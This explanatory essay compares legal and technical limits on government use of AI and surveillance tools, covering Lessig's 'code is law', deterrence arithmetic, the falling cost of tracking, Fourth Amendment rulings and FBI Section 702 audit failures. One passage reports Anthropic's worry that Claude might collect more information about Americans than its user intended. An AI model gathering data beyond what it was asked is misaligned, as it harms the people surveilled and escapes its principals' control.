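# Technical and Legal Limits on Government Use of AI Infrastructure

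## Two ways to limit what a government can do

Governments run AI models, rent the data centres that host them, control trade in the chips that power them and hold large amounts of personal data that the models can process. Legal and technical limits restrain these uses. A legal limit is a rule in a constitution, statute, court order or contract that forbids a use and relies on people to obey or enforce it. A technical limit is a property of a machine, program or cryptographic system that prevents a use or makes it harder, whatever the user intends. Many rules can take either form, such as a rule that officials may search a database for citizens' messages only with a recorded reason and approval.

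If a legislature enacts the rule and does nothing else, an official can still type in a citizen's name, with no reason and no approval, and get the messages. The official has broken the law, but will be punished only if an auditor notices the search, a superior or prosecutor decides to act on it, and a court or tribunal imposes a penalty. Many officials will comply without any of that, because they respect the law or value their careers.

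Engineers can instead write the rule into the search program, so that it returns no results until the official enters a reason and an approver agrees to the request. The program can check that the official entered some text and that the approver agreed, but it can't judge whether the reason is good. If the approver agrees to every request, the rule barely limits the official.

The FBI has been subject to both legal and technical limits. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the collected messages include some to and from Americans. The FISA Court, which reviews foreign intelligence surveillance mostly in secret, objected to the way FBI staff searched them. In 2019 the bureau changed its software so that staff had to record a justification for each search on an American,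 but government lawyers still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021, according to the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG). A later rule required an FBI attorney to approve batch searches. The bureau also reconfigured the batch tool so that users had to indicate their compliance before running one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This step works more as a reminder than as a barrier, since a user can confirm compliance without having complied.

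### What a state can do with AI infrastructure

AI infrastructure means the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and data stores on which AI systems run. A state can buy the chips that do the arithmetic, forbid their export or require features that report on their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that regulators turn to chips first because officials can find, withhold and count a large stock of chips more easily than a model's abilities or its training data. Data centres house the chips, and a government can build its own or inspect and shut down those on its territory. Cloud services rent out the same machines by the hour. An agency that rents them can get a lot of computing power quickly, but the provider can close its account. The state can also order the provider to hand over other customers' stored data.

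AI models can read, translate, summarise and rank more messages than any staff of analysts could, which removes an old restraint on surveillance, the cost of watching people. Data stores supply the material, and a state can search them by name or combine tax, travel and phone records that separate agencies once kept apart. What officials may do with these tools depends partly on the terms of purchase. Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, traced a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to a January memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, which ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Such a term removes the vendor's own restrictions, so the contract forbids only what the law already forbids.

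Control over several of these parts depends on who holds the model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. They are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model, or train it further, without asking the company that made it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can therefore cut off a customer, but it loses that ability once it hands them over.

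An encryption key is a number that a program uses to scramble or unscramble data. In public-key systems, each person has a public key to give away and a private key to keep secret. The notes to *Code v2* (2006), by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, explain that a sender scrambles a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can unscramble it. A digital signature uses the keys in the opposite order. The signer applies a private key to a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

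In the search program, the approval could be a judge's digital signature on the request, which an official could not forge without the judge's private key. The program would need a way to verify which public key is the judge's, a problem Lessig's notes also address. The usual solution is a trusted third body that issues signed certificates confirming who owns each key, but whoever controls that body could certify a key for a judge who does not exist.

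### Parchment and code

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), James Madison doubted that a constitution could restrain the branches of government just by defining their powers precisely. He called such written limits "parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power" and took his evidence from two American states. One was Virginia, whose constitution required legislative, executive and judicial powers to stay separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the judges and the executive nonetheless depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their posts, and that the legislature had often decided matters that belonged to the courts. If anyone objected, the legislature could pass its decision as a statute, which bound the other branches.

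Pennsylvania had gone further and set up a council of censors to look for breaches of its constitution. In 1783 and 1784 the council found that the legislature had passed many bills without first printing them for the public, violated trial by jury, and altered judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed. Madison concluded that written limits alone were not a sufficient guard, and that each branch should have some constitutional control over the others. He feared the legislature most and attributed much of the Pennsylvania executive's misconduct to the war, but with surveillance and AI the executive is the more obvious concern.

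Scholars of the early internet pointed to a different sort of barrier. Joel Reidenberg's *Lex Informatica* (1998) argued that technical capabilities and design choices, including default settings, impose rules on everyone who uses a network, and that policymakers should learn to recognise and encourage such rules. An engineer who decides what a system records, for example, is making information policy even if no one voted on it. Kaminski (2023), discussing the article, stresses that people make these rules outside the legal system, in institutions of their own.

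Lessig, then at Harvard Law School, popularised the idea in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, through the threat of punishment; social norms, through other people's disapproval; markets, through price; and architecture, the way the world is built, which makes some acts hard or impossible. In cyberspace the architecture is code, meaning software and hardware. His stock example is the theft of car radios. A legislature could raise the penalty to life in prison, or manufacturers could build radios that work only in the car they came with. Either might stop the thefts, but the locked radio costs less and avoids a barbaric sentence.

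The four also affect one another. In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), Lessig lists ways a government might cut smoking: ban it, tax it, pay for advertisements against it, or make manufacturers take out the nicotine. The last uses law to change architecture, as would an act of parliament requiring an agency to install the search program. Architecture can also constrain governments. Lessig notes that Germany put its constitutional court in Karlsruhe and the Czech Republic put its own in Brno, away from the capitals, so that distance would reduce the pressure politicians could put on judges.

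In *On liberty in cyberspace* (2000), a short essay usually known as "Code Is Law", Lessig warns that technical limits can change. The internet's basic protocols moved data without identifying its content or sender, which made people hard to trace and speech hard to censor. Lessig wrote that "the code is not fixed", although many users took this freedom to be part of the internet's nature. Companies were already adding layers to identify users and rate content for commercial reasons, without any government order, and a government could help them do so. Anyone who relies on a technical limit therefore has to ask who writes the code and what might induce them to change it. Critics dispute how much of this account is right. For example, Mayer-Schönberger's *Demystifying Lessig* (2008) objects to the weight it puts on market choices.

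For Lessig, architecture is unusual because it takes effect without anyone's decision once it is in place. A lock works without the police, prosecutors and courts that laws need. He saw a danger in this and illustrated it with nuclear missiles. In the original design, a launch required crews in the silos to carry out the order, but the army's tests found the crews increasingly unreliable. Wiring every missile to a single button on the president's desk would be more dependable, but it would also take away the crews' chance to refuse. Government software can likewise add or remove checks. A program that will not run an unapproved search adds one, while a model that reads intercepted messages in place of a hundred analysts removes a hundred people, any of whom might have objected.

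### Five questions to ask of any limit

Legal and technical limits can both fail, so it helps to ask of each whether it acts before or after a breach, who can lift it, whether outsiders can see if it holds, how hard it is to get around, and whether it can adapt to a case that nobody foresaw.

Timing matters most when the harm cannot be undone, as when an official reads a private message. Lessig gives the example of a neighbour's empty house in hot weather. Trespass law would punish an intruder afterwards, while a locked door keeps the intruder out. But Lessig adds that people who have internalised a rule feel bound by it before they act, so a statute can restrain an honest official in advance even though its penalties come later.

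Legislatures can lift a legal limit, as can courts that reinterpret it and sometimes officials who privately adopt a loose reading. Whoever administers the system can lift a technical limit, as can the vendor and anyone who can give the vendor orders. Engineers have proposed chips that cap the computing power a user can devote to training a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists as an advantage that such mechanisms could work without a trusted network connection or anyone's institutional compliance. But somebody would still set the cap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore argues that no government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over the enforcement layer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that a global regime to control computing would have significant potential for abuse.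 It considers chips that only verify what their owners report much less dangerous, because these give governments no new power to restrict anyone.

A limit can hold or fail without outsiders being able to tell. Anyone can read a statute, but few people can check whether an intelligence agency complies with it. Code can be just as hard to check. Lessig's essay describes RealJukebox, a music program that searched its users' hard disks and reported back to the company in secret until somebody discovered it in 1999. The search program might have a similar flaw, such as a second way in for administrators that leaves no record, and no citizen could tell from outside.

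Someone willing to accept enough effort or risk can get past almost any limit. A burglar can pick the lock or break down the door, but as Lessig says, the door still constrains, "just not absolutely". Breaking a statute carries the risk of punishment. Defeating the search program might take a stolen key, a cooperative engineer, or a copy of the database on a machine that lacks the program.

Laws usually adapt to unusual circumstances better than technical limits do. Cato Unbound, an online forum for policy debate, contrasts a posted speed limit of 25 miles an hour with a speed bump. The bump enforces the limit but also delays ambulances, while an ambulance driver can ignore the sign and explain later. Similarly, an official hunting a kidnapper at three in the morning could break the statute and defend the decision in court, but could not get past a program that needs approval from someone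 who is asleep. Engineers can add an emergency override, but somebody must then decide who may use it, and nearly every change that makes a limit more adaptable also gives somebody a new way to lift it.

### A small model of deterrence

The question of cost lends itself to a little arithmetic. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974) treats an offence as an economic choice: a person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let B be what an official gains from one forbidden search, p the chance of punishment and S the size of the punishment. If the official cares only about averages, the law deters when pS is greater than B. A technical limit that costs C to get round deters when C is greater than B. Where both are in place, the official has to pay C and also run the risk of punishment, so the search is not worth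 making when

C + pS > B.

In this example, the search is worth $10,000 to the official. The punishment, such as a lost career, would cost the official $100,000, and one in twenty unlawful searches leads to it. Getting round the software takes effort and favours worth $6,000.

| Situation | C | pS | C + pS | Deterred when B = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 0 | 5% × 100 = 5 | 5 | No |
| Software alone | 6 | 0 | 6 | No |
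| Law and software | 6 | 5% × 100 = 5 | 11 | Yes |
| Law and software, with most breaches hidden | 6 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 8 | No |
| Law and software, with one bypass serving 20 searches | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 | 5% × 100 = 5 | 5.3 | No |

Technical and legal limits can together prevent breaches that neither would prevent alone. Without the software, the law must punish more than 10 per cent of breaches to deter them; with the software, it need only punish more than 4 per cent. The last row matters for governments because they seldom want just one search. A safeguard that an official must break afresh for each search adds the same effort every time, but one that an administrator can switch off once adds almost none to the thousandth search.

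In the model, doubling p also has the same effect as doubling S. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. If they are right, a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 deters better than a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, though the expected loss is 5 in both cases.

A bigger difficulty arises when the offender works for the state, because the state, unlike Becker's criminals, employs the police. An official who follows a superior's orders may face almost no chance of punishment, which puts p close to zero, and a government can eliminate S by pardoning its own people or changing the law. Madison's Virginia was in roughly this position, since its judges were paid by the body they were supposed to check. C may then be the only deterrent left, which is the best reason for wanting technical limits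 on governments. That reason holds only if the same government cannot order the engineers to remove the check, because then C also goes to zero.

The model leaves out honest error. An official who misreads the rule, or does not realise that a search will reach protected messages, is not weighing gain against penalty, so a harsher S has no effect. Training may help, and the FBI's 2024 querying procedures require a yearly course for access to raw Section 702 data. System design may also help. The FISA Court (2021) explained that making staff write down their reason before they could see the contents a search had found would help them remember the standard and apply it with some thought. According to the Justice Department, the FBI also began in June 2021 to require staff to opt in before a search would cover raw Section 702 data, so someone who forgets the setting now searches too little instead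 of too much.

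## Cost as an unplanned limit on surveillance

Until recently, police could not watch everyone because they could not pay enough people to do it. Following one person around the clock takes a team, and somebody has to read the team's notes. No legislature set this limit, and it restrained dishonest officials as much as honest ones. In the deterrence model above, this cost reduces an official's gain from a search even without a penalty. The limit resembles a technical one, except that nobody designed it and a company can lift it unintentionally by selling a cheaper tracking device.

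*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) distinguishes explicit constraints, such as a fence, from latent ones, which are side effects of the state of technology. One of its examples is court files, many of which are open to the public and contain social security numbers or bank details. When courts kept these files on paper, anyone who wanted those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and look through thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so there was little need for a law against it. Searchable court websites removed that protection without anyone having voted to remove it.

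Surden bases this use of "right" on the work of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined one person's legal right by other people's duty to refrain from something. If expense reliably makes others refrain, the person has something that works like a right. When technology removes the expense, Surden calls the result a "rights-shift" and compares it to the repeal of a privacy law. Surden does not claim that every such protection is worth keeping. Expense blocks harmless searches along with harmful ones, so a statute that replaces it can be narrower.

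### The price of following someone

Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated how the cost to federal agents of secretly and continuously tracking a vehicle had changed. They counted only what each operation adds, such as wages, fuel and service fees, and left out reusable equipment and the cost of analyzing the results.

Most of the figures are based on the cost of an FBI agent's time. Pay and benefits came to about $130,962 a year for 2,600 working hours, or roughly $50 an hour. A suspect can easily spot or lose a single agent, so a covert team forms a "surveillance box" of five, with someone on every route the suspect might take. That costs $250 an hour on foot and $275 with five cars. Two agents need an hour to install a GPS tracker and another hour to remove it, and the subscription is $40 a month. Phone companies can locate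 their customers' phones anyway, and in 2009 they sold this information to police at widely varying prices.

| Method | Average cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days | How many times more the car team costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert car team (five cars) | $275 | $184,800 | 1 |
| Covert foot team (five agents) | $250 | $168,000 | 1.1 |
| Radio beeper (two agents in one car) | $105.30 | $70,760 | 2.6 |
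| Phone location, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $2,800 | 66 |
| Phone location, AT&T | $1.19 | $800 | 231 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 | 770 |
| Phone location, Sprint | $0.04 | $30 | 6,160 |

A 28-day operation lasts 672 hours, so the car team costs 672 × $275 = $184,800. The tracker costs $40 + (4 × $50) = $240. It would cost the same for a single day, so police save nothing by stopping early.

In 2012 the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Bankston and Soltani calculate that covertly following 3,000 targets without them, with five agents on each, would take 15,000 agents working around the clock, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed. At the 50-hour week the FBI expects, each target would require about 17 agents, or some 50,000 in total.

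Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for American courts that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. The beeper passes, because it is only 2.6 times cheaper than the car team. The GPS tracker fails, because it is nearly 300 times cheaper than the beeper. They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger problem seems to be that they compare each tool with the generation before it. Three successive fivefold cuts would lower the cost of surveillance from the car team's $275 an hour to $2.20, a 125-fold drop, without triggering the rule.

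### How courts have adjusted

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. Orin Kerr's *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) argues that the Supreme Court interprets the amendment by trying to preserve the existing balance of power. The Court tightens the rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier to get, so police need a warrant to point a thermal imaging device at a home. It loosens the rules when a tool helps criminals, so police can search a car without a warrant.

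*United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a GPS device that police had fixed to a suspect's car for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search, but the majority relied on the physical attachment of the device, which would not protect someone tracked through their own phone. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, considered the labour that such tracking once required. He wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", and joked that the founders' generation would have needed a very tiny constable hidden in a coach. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices shared that view. Alito cited no costs and did not say exactly when tracking becomes a search. Bankston and Soltani wrote their essay to supply the cost figures.

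*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. Under an older rule, the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial. The Court refused to apply that rule to phone location, partly because people can hardly live without a phone. It also observed that the records let police trace anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time. No surveillance team could do that at any price, so *Carpenter* fits the theory better than *Jones* does.

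In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the protection to short periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone near a place at a given time. Google's records could place a phone within 20 metres, about every two minutes. The majority held that acquiring the data was a search, rejecting the government's argument that a brief stretch was too little to count, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

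All three results fit Kerr's theory, though fitting a theory to past cases is easier than predicting new ones. Christopher Slobogin (2012), a law professor at Vanderbilt, objected that most of Kerr's examples support the theory only weakly, and that it is a form of originalism, which interprets the constitution by its meaning when it was adopted. Kerr denied that the theory was originalist but conceded that it does not settle hard cases. In *Chatrie*, Kerr's *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government, which lost on whether a search had taken place.

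### What AI makes cheap

GPS trackers and phone records cut the cost of collecting information. A list of places and times is also quick to analyse, so Bankston and Soltani could leave out that step with little loss of accuracy. Recorded speech and written documents take far more work to analyse. Somebody has to listen or read, often in a foreign language, and then notice that a caller on one recording also appears in a bank file. An agency could hold far more recordings than its staff would ever hear, which protected most of the people recorded.

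AI models can now do each of these jobs. Suppose an agency records the calls of 1,000 people for 28 days, at half an hour per person per day, for a total of 14,000 hours. Paying agents $50 an hour to listen to the calls once would cost $700,000. Transcribing them would cost $5,040 at the $0.006 a minute ($0.36 an hour) that OpenAI charged when it launched a transcription service in 2023. Having a language model read the roughly 126 million words of transcripts would add $1,260, assuming a price of $10 per million words. The agents would therefore cost about 111 times as much as the AI models, which would cost $6,300 in total.

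Models make mistakes in transcribing and interpreting calls, so a careful agency would have a person check whatever the model flags. If it flags 1 per cent of the recordings, checking them takes 140 hours and adds $7,000, which more than doubles the bill. But the remaining labour now depends on how many calls the model flags rather than how many people the agency records. With the same staff, the agency could record ten times as many people if it set the model to flag a tenth as many calls per person.

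The US government already buys such models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon has used a version for national security customers since March 2025, and by January 2026 its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer that version to all three branches of government. This does not show that any agency has used a model to surveil the public at home. Anthropic could not easily tell, because it cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

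Machine reading also weakens a familiar argument for privacy. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) discusses digital dragnets designed to avoid many of the usual problems of mass surveillance, and predicts that they will erode most of the privacy grounds for constitutional protection. If a model reads a million messages and shows an officer three, the other senders have little basis to complain that an officer read their mail. Arguments from cost are less affected, because they concern how much power the state has gained, whether a person or a machine does the reading.

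### Putting the cost back

Another response is to deliberately make surveillance slow again. Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018) collects examples of systems designed to be inefficient. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends all trades through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds, to reduce the advantage of high-speed traders. An iPhone locks for one minute after the fifth wrong passcode and for an hour after the ninth.

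Ohm, a law professor, and Frankle, a computer scientist, suggest that regulators could use the same technique to restore the costs that Surden describes. In their "server on Mars" example, a face-recognition service would have to wait before naming a stranger, as if its signals had to travel to Mars and back. They suggest a delay of four minutes, by which time a stranger in the street has usually walked on. Regulators could lengthen the delay for other dangers, such as someone watching a child in a park.

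A four-minute delay on each search would do less to restrain a government, because an agency with stored records can wait and can run thousands of searches at once. If the system accepted only one search at a time, the agency could make 360 a day. That limit would hardly affect a detective with a single case, but it would prevent the agency from searching for every resident of a city. Whoever runs the system could still shorten or remove the delay, but nobody could similarly reduce or eliminate the wages of a surveillance team.

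### Whether existing law is enough

During the dispute over its Pentagon contract, Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better training might fix that problem, but the first argument grows stronger as models improve. That argument also follows from Surden's reasoning, since legislators had little reason to prohibit agencies from reading everything in their archives when no agency could do so.

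One reply, drawn from Kerr's work, is that courts have adjusted to new technology before. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr as calling equilibrium-adjustment "now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology", based on *Carpenter* and an earlier ruling on smartphones, *Riley v. California* (2014). Kerr wants courts to wait until a technology settles and thinks legislatures do better in the meantime because they can revise their rules more easily. An early ruling may persuade Congress that the courts have dealt with the matter, and a wrong ruling can last. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover wiretaps, and it did not reverse that position for 39 years. Justice Antonin Scalia called this sort of caution "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty" in a 2010 case about an employee's text messages.

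Waiting also has drawbacks. *Chatrie* came ten years after Google received its first geofence warrant. By then Google had moved the location data from its servers to users' phones, in July 2025, and told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. Language models have changed so much from year to year that a court waiting for them to settle might wait indefinitely. The thermal-imaging ruling offers little help either, because it covered devices "not in general public use", and the public already uses language models.

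*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* also concern how police obtain records from a company. Models save the most labour later, when an agency analyses records it already holds, and a rule about obtaining records may not cover that analysis. Legislatures and agencies can write rules that do, as they did for searches of Section 702 data.

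## Section 702: how a surveillance statute sets limits and where they failed

Section 702 limits which messages agencies may collect and how their staff may search them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered foreign intelligence collection by a classified directive, and critics objected that Congress had never authorised it. To bring the secret programme under law, Congress passed a temporary statute in 2007 and replaced it with Section 702 in 2008. Each version had an expiry date, so lawmakers have had to reconsider the rules every few years. In 2024 they renewed Section 702 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which tightened the rules on FBI searches. The statute lapsed on 12 June 2026, but its rules still apply to collection under a court order that runs until March 2027.

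### From certification to collection

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign separate certifications for foreign intelligence on four subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. The government submits them to the FISA Court along with its procedures for choosing targets, for searching what it collects, and for keeping or sharing information about Americans. The court checks these against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and considers how well the agencies followed the earlier rules. Its approval lasts up to a year. RISAA requires the court, which otherwise hears only from the government, to appoint at least one outside lawyer to assist it unless it finds a reason not to.

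The court sometimes refuses to approve an agency's procedures. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to protecting the United States from a listed threat, but information about an American counts only if it is necessary for that purpose. In February 2025 the court found that the procedures of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA for the new drug certification did not spell out the stricter test. It expected collection on the drug trade to bring in many Americans' messages that would fail the test, and it rejected the procedures. In April it approved a version that stated the test and gave staff guidance on applying it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) cites this as an example of close judicial review. The board, a federal watchdog, lacked a quorum, so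 its staff published the report without a vote.

Analysts then choose the targets, and the court does not approve each one. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), an NSA analyst must explain in writing, from specific facts, why a target is likely to have information that a certification covers. The target must be a foreigner whom the analyst reasonably believes to be abroad. The NSA may not target an American anywhere, or target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of someone in the United States. After the analyst enters the target's email address or phone number, the government can order the email or phone provider to hand over the target's communications. Justice Department lawyers later review every targeting decision. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

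If a target in Turkey exchanges emails with a cousin in Ohio, the NSA gets the cousin's emails too. Lawyers call this incidental collection, although the government expects it and often values it. The agency does not get the cousin's messages to other people unless they are also targets. The FBI receives only material from targets relevant to its full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 per cent of the total in 2025, or some 10,600 people.

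RISAA also expanded the range of companies the government can compel to help. In 2022 the FISA Court had ruled that one provider fell outside the statute's definition of a communications company. Congress responded by extending the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. The Justice Department promised in letters to Congress to apply the new wording only to the kind of company the court had excluded, and it told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it has kept the promise. The narrow reading depends on those letters, so a later attorney general could apply the definition as written.

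### How staff may search for an American

The agencies store the messages in databases, and a US-person query searches them for an American's name, number or address. The query collects no new messages, but it leads staff directly to those of someone the NSA could not have targeted. The search procedures therefore require the person searching to intend to find foreign intelligence, to have specific facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find some, and to design the search to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily.

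Suppose an FBI analyst finds a hospital engineer's email address in the files of a foreign hacking group. A search for that address would probably meet the standard, because its appearance in the files is a specific fact that supports the search, and the address is a narrow term. A search for the engineer's surname alone might fail, because it could return messages about unrelated people with the same name. An analyst's search for a former partner would fail because it would have no intelligence purpose.

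RISAA turned several existing FBI policies into law, including a written reason before each search for a US person and attorney approval of batch searches, which run many terms under one justification. Every search for a US person now needs approval from a supervisor or FBI attorney, and a search for a politician or journalist needs approval from the deputy director. An analyst who reasonably believes that a search could help save a life may run it without approval. RISAA also bans searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime, except in response to a threat to life or to meet legal duties such as disclosing evidence to a defendant.

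The FBI's system records the search term, date, reason and analyst's name for each query. FBI auditors check the records every week, and Justice Department lawyers must review each US-person query within 180 days. The department reports every violation to the FISA Court and Congress, and the FBI immediately suspends access for the staff involved, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet.

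### What the audits found

A FISA Court opinion of April 2022 made public that government reviewers had found more than 278,000 improper FBI searches from 2020 onwards. Over the years, the FBI has improperly searched for protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement. Batch searches can raise violation totals quickly, because if an analyst runs fifty terms together and two fail the standard, reviewers count all fifty as violations.

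The number of searches for Americans has since fallen sharply at the FBI, though not at the other agencies.

| Year | US-person search terms, FBI | US-person search terms, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's figures run from December to November and count each search term once, even if staff search for it ten times. The other agencies' totals leave out the NSA's searches of metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when. By this measure, the FBI now searches for slightly fewer Americans than the other three agencies combined. But its searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to operational need and to staff growing more familiar with the rules, though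 it had not surveyed staff.

The FISA Court had two sets of audits for its March 2025 opinion. In one, Justice Department lawyers examined 19,364 searches of all kinds in 17 FBI field divisions and found that 171 (0.9 per cent) failed the three-part standard. In the other, they reviewed 4,732 US-person queries made after RISAA took effect in April 2024 and found that 31 (0.66 per cent) failed. Samples the court described earlier had failure rates of 1.8 per cent in April 2023, 4.2 per cent in April 2024 and 1.1 per cent in September 2024.

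A few people can change these percentages substantially. One division produced 46 of the 171 failures, from only 396 searches. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the FBI's error rate was 5.29 per cent, largely because one analyst misunderstood the rules. It would otherwise have been 1.61 per cent. Even taken at face value, the failure rate only halved between the 2023 and 2025 samples, while the number of US-person search terms fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Most of the privacy gain therefore seems to come from the FBI making fewer searches, rather than from a higher share of them being proper.

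### Searches that the audits missed

Since 2014 one of the FBI's main databases had included a tool called the participants filter. After running a search, an analyst could open a list of everyone who had communicated with a target, see how often each person appeared, and select one to read that person's messages. The FBI treated this as sorting results the analyst already had. Justice Department lawyers noticed the tool during a visit to a field office in August 2024. In February 2025 they concluded that each selection was a new search, with the chosen person's account as the search term.

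If the person an analyst selected in the filter was American, the analyst should have recorded a reason and, after RISAA, obtained approval. The software did not prompt analysts to do either, and it did not log their selections as searches. The department told the FISA Court that it had no historical data to judge whether analysts had complied. The FBI turned off the filter, rebuilt it so that each use shows the usual prompts and is logged, and turned it back on later in 2025.

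The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed part of what the first search had already returned. The Justice Department judged that most of the filtered searches, "but not necessarily all", would have met the standard. The staff's argument is reasonable about how much extra material analysts saw. But an analyst who searches for a foreign target and then picks out one American correspondent is now investigating that American, and the rules on written reasons and approval exist to control that choice.

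The filter also affects what the compliance rate means. Auditors can review only searches that the software logs, so the 0.66 per cent is the failure rate among logged searches. Let U be the number of unlogged searches for Americans over the same period, and g the share of them that broke the rules. The rate for all searches is then

(31 + gU) ÷ (4,732 + U).

If there were 2,000 unlogged searches and 10 per cent were improper, the overall rate would be 231 ÷ 6,732, or 3.4 per cent, about five times the reported figure. If only 0.5 per cent were improper, the overall rate would be 0.6 per cent, slightly better than reported. Nobody knows how many searches went unlogged or what share of them were improper. That share may have been higher than the logged rate, because the filter lacked the prompts that the government credits with improving compliance.

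Searches can also escape the full audit without a faulty tool. The Justice Department reviews every search that the FBI labels as being for an American, so a search wrongly labeled as not involving one falls outside that review. In a December 2024 quarterly report, the government counted 2,275 US-person queries and 56 more that FBI staff had mislabeled in this way. Staff may also read through the messages by hand, which leaves no search to audit and may expose more people's messages. Justice Department lawyers told the board's staff that they had heard anecdotes of FBI personnel doing this, possibly to avoid the paperwork.

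AI models could widen this gap. The agencies define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Section 702 information. A model might not need a search term to read a target's entire correspondence and summarise what each American had written. Lawyers could then argue, as the FBI did about the filter, that the model was only processing results. On a related question, the FISA Court ordered the government to report promptly any change to the rule that a human analyst must review Section 702 information before the NSA distributes it.

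### Messages that the FBI should have deleted

The FBI must generally delete unreviewed raw Section 702 material within five years after the relevant certification expires, and it relies on software to do this. In November 2020 a coding error in an update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments, so the FBI wrongly kept 72,391,011 items. Some were collected under Section 702 certifications from 2015 and 2016, and the rest under other parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that require individual court orders.

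FBI staff opened 130,514 of these items after the deletion date, and 193 reports or other disclosures contained information from them. The bureau later told the court that it had deleted all but 380, which it was keeping because of lawsuits or until it had recalled reports that used them. Penalties do not deter honest errors like this one, but a count of items past their deletion date might have exposed it much sooner.

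In a separate fault, an FBI tool automatically marked some items, for example as empty. The deletion program could treat any marked item as if a person had reviewed it, and keep it longer. The FBI turned off the last of these automatic marks in October 2024. It cannot tell which existing marks came from the tool, so it does not know how much it kept by mistake.

Software faults can also delay reports to overseers. The NSA must report within five business days of learning that a current target is American or in the United States. After it began moving to a new reporting system in August 2024, late reports rose from 63 in one quarter to 889 in the next, although the government said the change had not caused more targeting errors. RISAA required a study of whether the FBI's databases could check compliance in near-real time. The study concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to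 install such technology within a year.

### The unpublished opinion of March 2026

In March 2026 the FISA Court issued another opinion, which is classified but which the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* reported on in April. According to the Brennan Center's account of their stories, the FBI had been using a second filtering tool without following RISAA's requirements, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The Brennan Center concludes that the violations are continuing and that all three agencies' search counts for 2025 are incomplete.

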